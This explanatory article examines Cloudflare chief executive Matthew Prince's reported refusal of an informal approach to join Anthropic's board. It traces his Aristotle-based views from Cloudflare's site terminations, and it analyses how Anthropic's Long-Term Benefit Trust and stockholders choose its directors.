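# Matthew Prince's account of declining an approach about Anthropic's board

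## What Prince said in May 2026

In May 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had informally approached him about joining its board and that he had declined. He added that he had sent the Amodeis, the brother and sister who run Anthropic, a copy of Aristotle's *Politics*, a treatise from the fourth century BC on who should govern a city and under what laws.

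That is a paraphrase of a post from Prince's account, @eastdakota. Searches turned up neither the post's text nor a news report about it, so the exact day is unknown, as is what he was replying to, if anything. It isn't certain that "informally" was his own word. No reply from the Amodeis or anyone else at Anthropic has surfaced.

If the paraphrase is faithful, Prince is a good witness to most of this account, since he knows whether he said no and whether he sent a book. Whether Anthropic "approached" him is less certain, because it depends on what somebody else meant. A person who tells Prince over dinner that he ought to be on the board may be trying to recruit him or just making conversation, and the two can leave with different ideas of which it was. Still, something of the kind probably happened, because the chief executive of a listed company would be taking a foolish risk by making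 up a story that people at Anthropic could flatly deny.

The post would also fit Prince's usual behavior. He put his own name to Cloudflare's public explanation of its outage on 18 November 2025, which went into such detail as the bug in the software that generated one particular file. Many chief executives would have left that to an engineer. The press coverage of him in May 2026 was instead about layoffs. Cloudflare cut about 1,100 jobs, a fifth of its staff, in a week of record revenue, and Prince attributed the cuts to AI, according to *Cloudflare Cuts 1,100 Jobs and Credits AI* (2026), an item in the newsletter AI the News That's Fit to Prompt. Fortune (2026) found the same explanation in the company's email to its staff.

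### The people and the companies

Prince went to law school but never practised. When he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute of which he is a member, his host recounted that he had gone on to Harvard Business School and met people there who later helped him start Cloudflare in 2010. At the time of the talk, Cloudflare was fifteen years old and was worth $42 billion on the stock market.

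When somebody opens a page on a site that uses Cloudflare, the request goes first to one of the company's data centres, which screens out attacks and can often return a stored copy of the page so that it loads faster. Visitors normally don't notice this. Prince told Vaughan (2025), for the *Fast Company* profile *Cloud Splitter*, that Cloudflare's service reaches six billion people a month. That would be nearly everyone who uses the internet, so the figure is best treated as a chief executive's rough estimate. The profile was mainly about Prince's campaign to stop AI companies from taking websites' content without permission. Anthropic is an AI company that gathers text from the web, which makes the approach somewhat odd. A later section discusses this and the two firms' other dealings.

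Anthropic's co-founders include Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Both appear under those titles on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic was still a private company when Prince posted in May, and it filed the document about five months later, on 26 October 2026.

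The Amodeis came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and that a group of his colleagues from the company became his co-founders. He said the group had been among the first to take seriously what researchers now call the scaling hypothesis, the idea that giving a fairly simple learning algorithm more computation and data makes the resulting system better at all kinds of mental tasks, without anyone having to program each skill. He was answering a question about whether Anthropic's talk of putting its mission first was just marketing.

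The question comes up partly because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. An ordinary company's directors may also consider the public, but they must be able to justify this as ultimately good for shareholders. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. When it announced in July that the economist Ben Bernanke had been appointed a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and said that the trustees hold no equity in the company. Prince's account concerns the board, and being a trustee does not give someone a seat on it.

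### What a board does, and what an informal approach is

A board of directors is a small group of people with legal authority over a company. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve decisions too large for managers to make alone, such as selling the company or listing its shares on a stock exchange. They don't run the business day to day. An outside director typically attends a handful of meetings a year and reads a lot of confidential material beforehand. In return for that access, the director owes the company care and loyalty, which in the United States are legal duties that shareholders can ask a court to enforce.

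A seat would have given Prince one vote on the board that could remove Dario Amodei, and regular access to Anthropic's finances and plans. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sat on the board, so he would also have been their colleague.

Board recruitment starts long before any vote. A sitting director, the chief executive, an investor or a headhunter might draw up a list of names and ask people whether they would consider the seat, whether they have the time, and whether anything in their business would get in the way. These informal approaches commit nobody, and several people may be asked the same questions in the same month.

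If the answer is encouraging, the company looks into the candidate's background and possible conflicts of interest. Whoever has the right to fill the seat then nominates the candidate or offers the seat outright. A vote or written appointment follows, the candidate formally accepts, and the company usually announces the appointment. The early questions are informal so that, if the candidate refuses, there is no nomination to withdraw and nobody has to explain in public why the appointment fell through.

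Prince also has experience on the appointing side, as co-chair of Cloudflare's board. In March 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced three new directors: Stacey Cunningham, a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, John Graham-Cumming, Cloudflare's former chief technology officer, and Karim Lakhani, a Harvard Business School professor. The company gave their names and past posts and quoted Prince welcoming them. When Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined Anthropic's board, Anthropic likewise published an account of his career and philanthropy, with a statement from Hastings about why he was joining. Unlike these appointments, an approach that is politely declined may leave no record beyond an email or the memory of a phone call.

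Prince could truthfully say that he turned Anthropic down even if Anthropic never offered him a seat, so a denial that it made an offer would not contradict his account. Anthropic's S-1 wouldn't settle the question either. US rules require a company to identify in that document its directors and anyone it has nominated or chosen to become one, but not people who turned down an approach. Prince's absence from the list would therefore be expected whether or not the story is right.

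### What nobody outside the conversation knows

The largest gap in Prince's account is who approached him, because that affects how close the approach was to an offer. The Trust can appoint a majority of the board, as The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) notes. If a trustee sounded Prince out, the approach came from the group that could have given him one of those seats. Dario or Daniela Amodei could have suggested him to the trustees but couldn't have appointed him to a Trust seat. An investor or a headhunter might have been even further from the decision. Nothing in the account indicates which seat the person had in mind, or whether they had a particular one in mind.

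That Prince sent the book to the Amodeis is weak evidence that they were the ones who approached him. They are the founders and public faces of the company, so someone with a point to make about Anthropic, or just a book to recommend, might well send it to them whoever had approached him.

The date of the approach is almost as uncertain. It came no later than May 2026, when Prince posted about it, and no earlier than Anthropic's first search for outside directors. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so that leaves a range of about five years, during which its board changed a good deal. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston, who has tracked whether the Trust uses its powers, points to Anthropic's announcement on 14 April 2026 that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. An approach in late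 April or May would therefore have been an invitation to join a board on which the Trust's appointees outnumbered the other directors, which they had not done a year or two earlier. Prince does not appear to have given a date, so people who treat the story as a comment on Anthropic's governance in spring 2026 are assuming one.

Nothing Prince is known to have said supports any of the obvious explanations for his refusal. Cloudflare does business with AI companies and also has disputes with them, so he might often have had to recuse himself as a director. He was also running a listed company, and he may have disliked something about Anthropic or its governance. The gift doesn't help to choose among these explanations, because someone can turn down a seat for lack of time and still send a book out of friendliness.

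Prince had drawn on Aristotle in his public writing about Cloudflare years before, so the choice of author was in character. It is unknown whether he sent the book with the refusal or months later, or whether he included a note or marked a passage. A marked passage would narrow down what he wanted the Amodeis to read, since the *Politics* is long and covers slavery, household management and the education of children as well as constitutions. Whether he explained the choice to them or to his readers on X is also unknown, as is whether the book reached the Amodeis or either of them read it.

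So far as public sources show, Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied any part of the account. Its silence is very little evidence either way, because companies seldom discuss people who turned down a board seat, out of courtesy to them and to whoever took the seat instead. Anthropic would have had the same reasons to keep quiet whether the account was accurate or exaggerated.

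## How Prince used Aristotle at Cloudflare, 2017 to 2025

By September 2025, eight months before he posted about Anthropic, Prince was already sending the *Politics* to people who run AI companies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince About Internet History*, he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that a handful of AI companies had invited him onto their boards and that he always said no. He said he had sent almost every AI chief executive a signed copy of the book, with a message that their work was incredibly important but that they had to think about ethics and how to create trust.

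He didn't name the companies. Anthropic may have been one of them, in which case he posted about the approach at least eight months after it happened. Or the approach may have come later, and he declined it as he had the others. He didn't explain the policy either, but because it covered every AI company, he probably didn't need a special objection to Anthropic. The Amodeis' copy was probably much like the others. "Almost every" sounds like an exaggeration, though he had made a similar boast earlier that year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bernard L. Schwartz Annual Lecture With Matthew Prince of Cloudflare*, he said he believed he had given away more copies of the *Politics* than anyone else, and that AI companies could learn from it how to build trust.

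His own interest in the book came from the question of whether and when Cloudflare should drop a customer because of what the customer published.

### Why losing Cloudflare can take a site offline

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an attacker uses many computers, often hijacked ones, to send a website more requests than its server can answer, so that real visitors can't get through. Cloudflare receives its customers' requests before their servers do, and its network is big enough to absorb the attack. The server usually belongs to a different company, the site's host. If Cloudflare drops a customer, the site's files stay on that server, but attackers can now overwhelm it.

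Prince used to argue that Cloudflare should leave customers alone because dropping one wouldn't remove anything from the internet. By 2017 he doubted that the argument still worked. He wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that attacks had grown so large that a site that upset anyone would go down without a network like Cloudflare's in front of it. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to stop protecting the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, so that they could knock it offline.

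The site's history supports what he said. GeekWire reported that the site had stayed up for months under attack while Cloudflare protected it. It went down once Cloudflare stopped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. It later came back with a competitor's help.

Patel (2024), in *Why Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince is the internet’s unlikely defender*, an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, suggested that this was a strange kind of power, because a host can delete a website, whereas Cloudflare steps aside and lets a mob take it offline. Prince partly agreed, but said that even a site with pictures of kittens needs protection now, because criminals scan the whole internet for machines to take over. There are also plenty of hosts but very few companies that do what Cloudflare does, so a site that has angered all of those companies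 will struggle to stay online.

### The Daily Stormer, 2017

For years Cloudflare's policy was to obey the law and otherwise ignore what its customers published. Prince wrote in a 2013 post, "A website is speech. It is not a bomb." ProPublica's *How One Major Internet Company Helps Serve Up Hate on the Web* later quoted the post.

In August 2017 the Daily Stormer helped organize a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where a counter-protester, Heather Heyer, was killed. The site then published an article attacking her. GoDaddy and then Google revoked its domain registration, Morris (2017) reported in Fortune. Cloudflare terminated the site's account on 16 August, according to CircleID (2017).

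Prince has given several reasons. In the public post, he wrote that the tipping point was a claim by the site's team that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. In a blunter email to staff, quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), he wrote that the people behind the site were "assholes and I'd had enough". Some years later, in the Knight Foundation's *Matthew Prince with Eric Goldman*, he told Goldman, a law professor, that a large customer had said "it's them or us". He also said that people at Cloudflare had already concluded that they would someday have to kick somebody off and then talk about why doing so was dangerous.

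All of these could be true at once. In his public post, Prince worried about whether Cloudflare could still say it had never dropped a customer under political pressure, but he didn't mention the commercial pressure from the large customer. That omission is awkward because so much of his case rests on openness.

The post also gives the standard for judging the decision, which is due process. Prince wrote that due process means participants in a system can know the rules it will follow, and that its decisions are public and not arbitrary. If Cloudflare had already published a rule that no customer may claim its endorsement, that rule would have covered the offense he described without anyone having to judge the site's politics. Cloudflare could have sent the site's owners the rule and the offending statement, given them a chance to retract it, and let somebody other than Prince hear an appeal.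 It would also have had to apply the same rule to a bank or a cooking blog that made the same sort of claim.

Cloudflare could instead have kept to its stated rule of following the law in the places where it operates. The Daily Stormer would then have remained a customer until a court or other authority ordered Cloudflare to drop it, and Prince's post cites no such order.

Cloudflare relied instead on a clause in its terms of service that let it terminate users "at our sole discretion". Customers could read the clause, but they could not use it to predict what would get them dropped. Gizmodo reported that Prince told employees the decision was his alone. He announced it openly and explained at length why it was dangerous, which is more than most companies would have done. But it was arbitrary by his own definition. He acknowledged this at the time, using the words "arbitrary" and "dangerous"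 in the email to staff, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare's CEO Has a Plan To Never Censor Hate Speech Again*, which reproduces part of an Ars Technica report.

### What he took from Aristotle

Aristotle's name doesn't appear in the 2017 post. Prince told Patel that he went to his philosophy textbooks when the Daily Stormer controversy broke out, to work out how a company could show it was being thoughtful and responsible. He began with James Madison, who drafted the First Amendment, and moved on to Aristotle because he believed Aristotle had inspired Madison.

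Prince came away with three conditions for a trustworthy government: transparency, consistency and accountability. He said people have to know what the laws are, and officials have to apply them the same way each time and be subject to them too. A later section compares his summary with the text of the *Politics*. He accepts that Cloudflare isn't a government, but he said more people use its network in a day than live in any country, so some of the principles by which governments earn trust ought to apply to it.

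The earliest known interview in which Prince brings up Aristotle is from August 2019, in Stratechery's *A Framework for Moderation*. In it, he called the rule of law an Aristotelian idea and contrasted it with free speech. He said Germans roll their eyes at the First Amendment, but everyone agrees with you about the rule of law. This mattered to Cloudflare because more than half its revenue came from outside the United States. He had also changed how he described himself. Slashdot reported that in late 2017 he called himself "almost a free-speech absolutist", but he told Goldman that he wasn't one at all and was "probably a due process absolutist".

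It is less clear how a company should act on the three conditions. In 2019, Prince mostly argued to Stratechery that companies like his should stay out of these decisions. Most visitors to a website don't know that Cloudflare is involved, so they can't see its decisions, check them for consistency or hold it to account. On this view, a company that can't meet the conditions shouldn't exercise the power. With Patel, he talked more as if Cloudflare could meet them by behaving like a good government, which he said it tried to do. An AI executive who received the book might draw either lesson from it.

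Cloudflare took the stricter view in *Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (February 2019). It argued that Facebook might reasonably set up its own body to review its decisions, because choosing content is part of Facebook's business, but that due process for basic internet services had to mean rules "set and adjudicated by external decision-makers".

### 8chan, 2019

Cloudflare departed from that position less than six months later. In August 2019 a gunman killed 20 people, by the count at the time, at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. He appeared to have first posted a statement on 8chan, a barely moderated forum that used Cloudflare. The men suspected of the Christchurch and Poway attacks had done much the same earlier that year.

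Prince at first defended keeping 8chan as a customer, telling the Guardian that many of Cloudflare's competitors were less law-abiding. According to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Terminates 8chan*, he changed his mind later that day. He then announced in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that service would end at midnight.

Prince conceded that the forum might not have broken the letter of the law, but he objected that it was "lawless by design" and had directly inspired tragic events. He told Thompson that three mass shooters had credited the forum and that its operators had done nothing about it.

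This was at least something like a rule, because somebody could test another website against it. But Cloudflare announced and enforced it in the same post, without any outside body taking part. Prince also wrote in the post that commercial success didn't give Cloudflare the political legitimacy to decide which content was good or bad. He didn't expect the decision to achieve much, because the Daily Stormer was back online and boasting of more readers than ever, and he thought 8chan would find another provider too.

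### Kiwi Farms, 2022

The next case was Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organized harassment. Campaigners pressed Cloudflare and other companies to drop it, and Fortune (2022) reported that Cloudflare initially defended the site's access to its services. On 31 August 2022, Prince and his colleague Alissa Starzak explained the reasoning in a long policy statement.

In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak separated content that Cloudflare hosts, which it may remove, from sites that it only protects. Cloudflare would withdraw protection from sanctioned organizations and from material such as child sexual abuse images, and would follow court orders, but it wouldn't cut off a site because it found the site repugnant. They compared doing so to a fire department refusing to save the homes of people with bad characters. They wrote that Cloudflare should not have that power,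 and that having used it twice didn't mean the company had been right.

Prince and Starzak also had a practical argument. After each of the earlier terminations, authoritarian governments tried far more often to get Cloudflare to drop human rights organizations, often quoting the company's own justification. They give no figures or examples, so it's hard to judge the size of the effect, but one would expect it to happen.

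Within days Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince wrote that threats on the site had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an immediate danger to human life, and that police were moving too slowly to deal with it. He said the decision wasn't a direct response to the campaign and asked people not to treat it as a precedent. This time, besides withdrawing its protection, Cloudflare showed visitors a page saying it had blocked the site.

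Many legal systems have an exception for emergencies, which is compatible with the rule of law if it is written down in advance. The policy published that week had no such exception. Prince seems to have seen the problem. He called the decision dangerous and complained that a company like his had no quick way to bring in the legal authorities. He also wrote that it would have been appropriate to wait for legal process in every earlier case, including the Daily Stormer and 8chan, so by 2022 he thought two of his three best-known decisions had been premature.

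### What critics said, and Prince's replies

Some critics thought Cloudflare should never have started dropping sites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2017 that the companies that dropped the Daily Stormer had set a dangerous precedent. Kevin Bankston, of the think tank New America, told Prince that he had strengthened the position of anyone who wanted infrastructure companies to remove content. Prince said he was skeptical of slippery-slope arguments but admitted that this one was real. New America reported that Cloudflare had received more than 7,000 requests to remove content in a little over three months, including one, about a cooking blog, that nobody at the company could explain.

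Others thought Cloudflare acted too late. Thompson wrote that the nearly universal response to the 8chan decision was "Finally", though he found Prince's reasons for waiting, and then for acting, fairly persuasive. ProPublica objected that, before any of the terminations, Cloudflare was giving neo-Nazi sites personal information about people who complained about them. The 2022 policy says people should be able to complain anonymously if necessary.

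Critics have also accused Cloudflare of being uneven in which customers it drops. Stratechery points out that Cloudflare dropped Switter, a social network for sex workers, after a 2018 American law made platforms liable for activity related to sex trafficking. 8chan was still a customer at the time. Prince could reply that this was consistent, since a law applied to Switter but not to 8chan. Still, Thompson thought the companies' response to the law had probably done more harm than good, so deferring to legislators doesn't always protect vulnerable people. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and online crime, has complained that many sites advertising services to cybercriminals also use Cloudflare.

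Prince's general defense is that such cases are rare and that he talks about them. He told Patel that there had been three in thirteen years, and that other companies tend to cite a paragraph of their terms of service and decline to comment. He deserves credit for talking about them. Their rarity is less reassuring than it sounds, because Cloudflare says it gets thousands of calls a day to drop sites over offensive content. If it refuses nearly all of them and grants three, customers need to know what made those three different, and the explanation changed each time.

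Patel objected that if Prince had to go back to Aristotle for first principles, there wasn't a rule to follow. Prince replied that there was a rule, but that it was different almost everywhere in the world. Patel then asked whether he would be more comfortable if the United States passed a law forbidding Cloudflare to kick people off. Prince had written that Cloudflare should not hold this power, but his answer was lukewarm. He said that clear laws make sense, but he doubted that a change in American law would alter what Cloudflare had to do elsewhere, and he said he didn't spend much time on a problem that came up so seldom.

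Thompson raised a similar objection in 2025, when Cloudflare was using its position to push AI companies to pay for the web content they collect. He asked whether Prince wanted power or not. Prince told Stratechery that he was happy for Cloudflare to have the power to stop cyberattacks and became nervous only when it had to judge whether content was good or bad. Under his plan, each AI company would use its own algorithm to decide what content was worth, and Cloudflare would run the payment system.

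## How Anthropic chose its directors up to May 2026

Three groups could have made Prince a director of Anthropic. Holders of common stock, which founders and employees usually have, filled some seats. Investors with voting preferred stock filled one, and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust filled the rest.

### Why Anthropic set up a trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors have to weigh the interests of stockholders, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects. The purpose is written into the certificate of incorporation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the certificates from 2021 to 2024. In the first, the purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". All the later ones replaced the quoted phrase with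 humanity's long-term benefit.

Either wording leaves the directors a lot of discretion. They could hold back a dangerous model and cite the purpose, or release it and argue that a richer Anthropic will do more good. The public can't vote them out if they choose badly, because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) points out, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a corporation's directors. Becoming a public benefit corporation lets directors consider other people's interests but doesn't make them accountable to those people.

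Anthropic thought this mattered more for AI than for most products. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but someone harmed by a stranger's use of an AI model has no contract with its maker. The company thought such harms could be unusually large, even threatening humanity, and that the law hadn't caught up. It therefore wanted people with no financial stake in the company to choose some of its directors. It didn't expect those people to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy, but thought they might matter in, for example, making sure that executives have reason to check new models for catastrophic risks, even if that lets a competitor get to market first.

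### What the trustees can do

Anthropic had a version of this plan in 2021, when its Series A funding documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company turned the committee into a trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explained the new design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, so they are reliable on what the documents contain but less so on whether the arrangement is wise.

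Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust. Unlike most trusts, which hold property for particular people, it serves a goal, which is the same as the company's. It holds all of Anthropic's Class T stock, which has almost no investment value but lets its holder elect and remove certain directors.

The trustees' other powers are weaker. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major steps, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring a majority of the company's shares. They can't veto these steps themselves and would have to work through the directors they elect. The trustees can also ask for any information they reasonably need, though Morley and colleagues note that the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

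Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year. The lawyers present this as a way for trustees to hold each other to the required standard, but a trustee who falls out with the others may also soon lose the seat.

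By spring 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five trustees left. Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic had announced Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, as a new trustee. Anthropic (2026) reported that in January 2026 Bahl and Robinson finished their terms and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined. That appears to leave three trustees for five places, which fits the later vacancies Kahn (2026) described in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. If the Trust was looking for a director in April or May, the choice was up to Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar.

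### The directors, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic phased in the Trust's right to elect directors. It wanted time to correct a new design, and it thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult. The Trust would first elect one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic didn't publish the milestones but promised the Trust a majority within four years, which meant by 2027.

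The later steps came sooner than that. In the comments on a critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), one reader quoted a press report from that spring that gave July 2024 for the second seat and November 2024 for the third. The trustees took longer to use these rights than to acquire them.

Yasmin Razavi, of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, holds the investors' seat. Anthropic created the seat in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round, to give investors direct representation. Investors in that round and later ones fill it. No announcement of Razavi's appointment has been found, so the date is uncertain, but she was a director by May 2024. There is also no stated reason for choosing her in particular.

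On 29 May 2024 the Trust appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, which makes software for handling data streams. Anthropic said in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* that his experience of building technology companies and his knowledge of data infrastructure would help it serve a growing number of business customers. It also announced that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. Stein-Perlman didn't find the departure suspicious, but readers who cared about safety noticed that a software executive had arrived as Muehlhauser left.

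The Trust made its next appointment a year later, on 28 May 2025. It chose Reed Hastings, who had run Netflix and served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Shah cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for a research program on AI and humanity, which Anthropic said was close to its own research interests.

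Chris Liddell joined the board on 13 February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. In Anthropic's announcement (2026), Daniela Amodei praised his judgment where technology, public service and governance meet. Other accounts mention qualifications that Anthropic may also have wanted but did not cite. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) notes his key role in taking General Motors public. Keegan, in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic adds veteran executive and former Trump administration official*, suggested that his ties to Trump's circle could help too, because Anthropic was reportedly on poor terms with the administration after resisting the use of Claude for surveillance.

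On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of Novartis. Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries, and compared that with getting powerful AI to people safely. Shah pointed to Narasimhan's record of handling breakthrough science responsibly.

Anthropic added that directors appointed by the Trust were now a majority. A majority of the seven seats is four, but the company had publicly credited the Trust with only three directors: Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. The fourth could be Liddell, since Anthropic never said who elected him. Stein-Perlman guessed instead that the company was counting Daniela Amodei. He believed, though he had no clear source, that her seat had come under the Trust's control in November 2024 and that the trustees had left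 her in it.

Liddell seems more likely. If the Trust elected him, its appointees went from three out of six to four out of seven when Narasimhan arrived, which fits Anthropic's use of "now". If Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei instead, the Trust would already have had three out of five after Hastings joined in 2025, and it would be odd for the company not to have mentioned that majority then. The two accounts may also describe different periods, since she could have held a Trust seat when the board had five members and a common stockholders' seat once it had seven.

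Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, after two years. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest, but that is a guess.

### Counting the votes

The clearest list of who elects whom comes from loops, who worked through Anthropic's certificate of incorporation in October 2026. The company had amended the certificate the month before, so the rules in May may have differed in places. If the division of seats was already the same, the board looked like this:

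| Who elects | Seats | 14 April 2026 | After 22 May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | 4 | Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

With every seat filled, the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three. After Kreps, one of the four, left, the same split would produce a three-to-three tie. Dario Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so his side would win. The Trust's directors could therefore no longer win a contested vote without support from another director.

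Dario Amodei would have an obvious conflict of interest in a vote to dismiss him, and loops thinks the tie-break wouldn't apply. If he didn't vote, the Trust's three directors could outvote Daniela Amodei and Razavi three to two. If he was allowed to vote, the result would be a tie, and a tied motion normally fails.

Boards seldom divide like this in practice. All the directors owe the company the same legal duties whoever elected them, and Hastings has no obligation to agree with Liddell. The trustees could restore their majority at any time by filling the vacancy, but they hadn't done so by the end of May, or by the time loops wrote in October.

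Under previous versions of the certificate, certain decisions needed approval from either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by the preferred stockholders. Anthropic hasn't published the agreement that listed those decisions. Three directors out of five is 60 percent, and four out of seven is about 57 percent, so the Trust's directors could have had a majority and still needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis to pass these measures. loops didn't find this rule in the current certificate but suspects that the investors' director still has some special powers under a separate agreement. It isn't public whether the rule was in force in spring 2026, or whether dismissing the chief executive was ever on the list.

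### Which seat Prince might have filled

No public record links Prince to any particular seat. The dates do make some possibilities easier to imagine than others.

All seven seats were taken from 14 April to 22 May 2026, so anyone who approached Prince in those weeks was either anticipating a departure or speaking loosely. The seat in question would most likely be Kreps's, since boards usually hear that a director is leaving before the public does. Prince would also have been a close match for Kreps, as both had co-founded and were still running companies that sell internet or data infrastructure to businesses. But this resemblance doesn't establish that Prince was approached about Kreps's seat, and he may have written his post before Kreps left.

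If the approach came between mid-February and mid-April, the obvious opening was the seat that went to Narasimhan. If it came earlier, the possible openings were his seat and Liddell's, although it is unclear when Anthropic decided to enlarge the board from five to seven.

The approach could also have come earlier, because Prince had told Stratechery by September 2025 that several AI companies had invited him onto their boards. The Trust seems to have had a second seat available from July 2024 until it appointed Hastings in May 2025. The trustees were presumably talking to candidates for some of those ten months, and their long list would plausibly have included a well-known founder who lectures on trustworthy institutions.

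Prince's job as a chief executive probably wouldn't have ruled him out, since Kreps and Narasimhan were both sitting chief executives when the Trust appointed them. We can't infer much from Liddell being a director of the Council on Foreign Relations and Prince and Narasimhan being members, because the Council has thousands of members, including a great many executives.

Whom Prince answered to would have depended on the seat. In one of the Trust's seats, a handful of trustees could have removed him at will, and he would have been the fourth vote that the Trust's side needed to win a split board. In a common stockholders' seat, he would have depended on the founders and whoever else held that stock.

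### Who finds the candidates

On paper the trustees choose the Trust's directors. It is much less clear who thinks of the names.

Some evidence suggests that the trustees do real work in choosing directors. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah thanked them for helping to build the Trust, "including the work of appointing board members like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings", as Anthropic quoted him. He didn't describe the work, which might have been a search from scratch or interviews with people the company had suggested.

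Management was certainly close to the process. Daniela Amodei supplied a welcoming statement for Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. For Liddell, the only statements were his own and hers, which said his experience was "exactly what we seek on our board". Shah, the Trust's chair, spoke for it on the other three occasions but wasn't quoted on this one, which is odd if the Trust did elect him. When Fontaine became a trustee, he mentioned conversations with both Amodeis as well as with the Trust's team. A prospective director would surely meet the founders too.

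After the period covered here, Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on the board committee that handles nominations, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It would be surprising if she hadn't helped recruit directors in May, but the later appointment doesn't prove that she did.

Candidates' names probably came from many sources, including the founders' own contacts, and the trustees made the final decision on the seats they filled. If so, a first call from one of the Amodeis or a friend of theirs would have been normal. Outsiders can't tell how often the trustees rejected a candidate management liked or proposed one it didn't.

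### Whether the Trust is independent

Stein-Perlman objected in 2024 that outsiders had no way of knowing whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The lawyers had described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change, as could the trustees and the directors until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also force a change without the trustees' consent.

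The last of these worried Stein-Perlman. Morley and colleagues wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time, but neither they nor Anthropic gave figures, and a 60 percent threshold would be much easier to reach than a 90 percent one. Stein-Perlman also argued that stockholders might never have to use the power, because trustees who knew about it would avoid provoking them. He suspected that Anthropic kept the trust agreement private because the terms would look weak.

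That suspicion is reasonable but far from proven. Private companies rarely publish agreements with their investors, and their reasons can be mundane. But Anthropic often cited the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety ahead of profit, and publishing one percentage would have done it little harm. Stein-Perlman said he might even be satisfied if an outside auditor read the agreement and reported back.

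Anthropic had defended the override from the start. It called the Trust an experiment, said people rarely get such a thing right on the first try, and wanted a way out if the trustees behaved badly or the design failed. Stein-Perlman accepted that somebody should perhaps have power over the Trust, but said he objected to the secrecy.

One fear was that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars, could vote the Trust away. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said in the press report that readers quoted under the post that the two companies held no voting shares, so they could not elect directors and would not count towards a supermajority. His answer addresses that fear well, but not the question of who did hold the votes. If the founders and employees held a large part of them, the Trust was fairly safe from outside investors but less safe from the people it was supposed to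 check.

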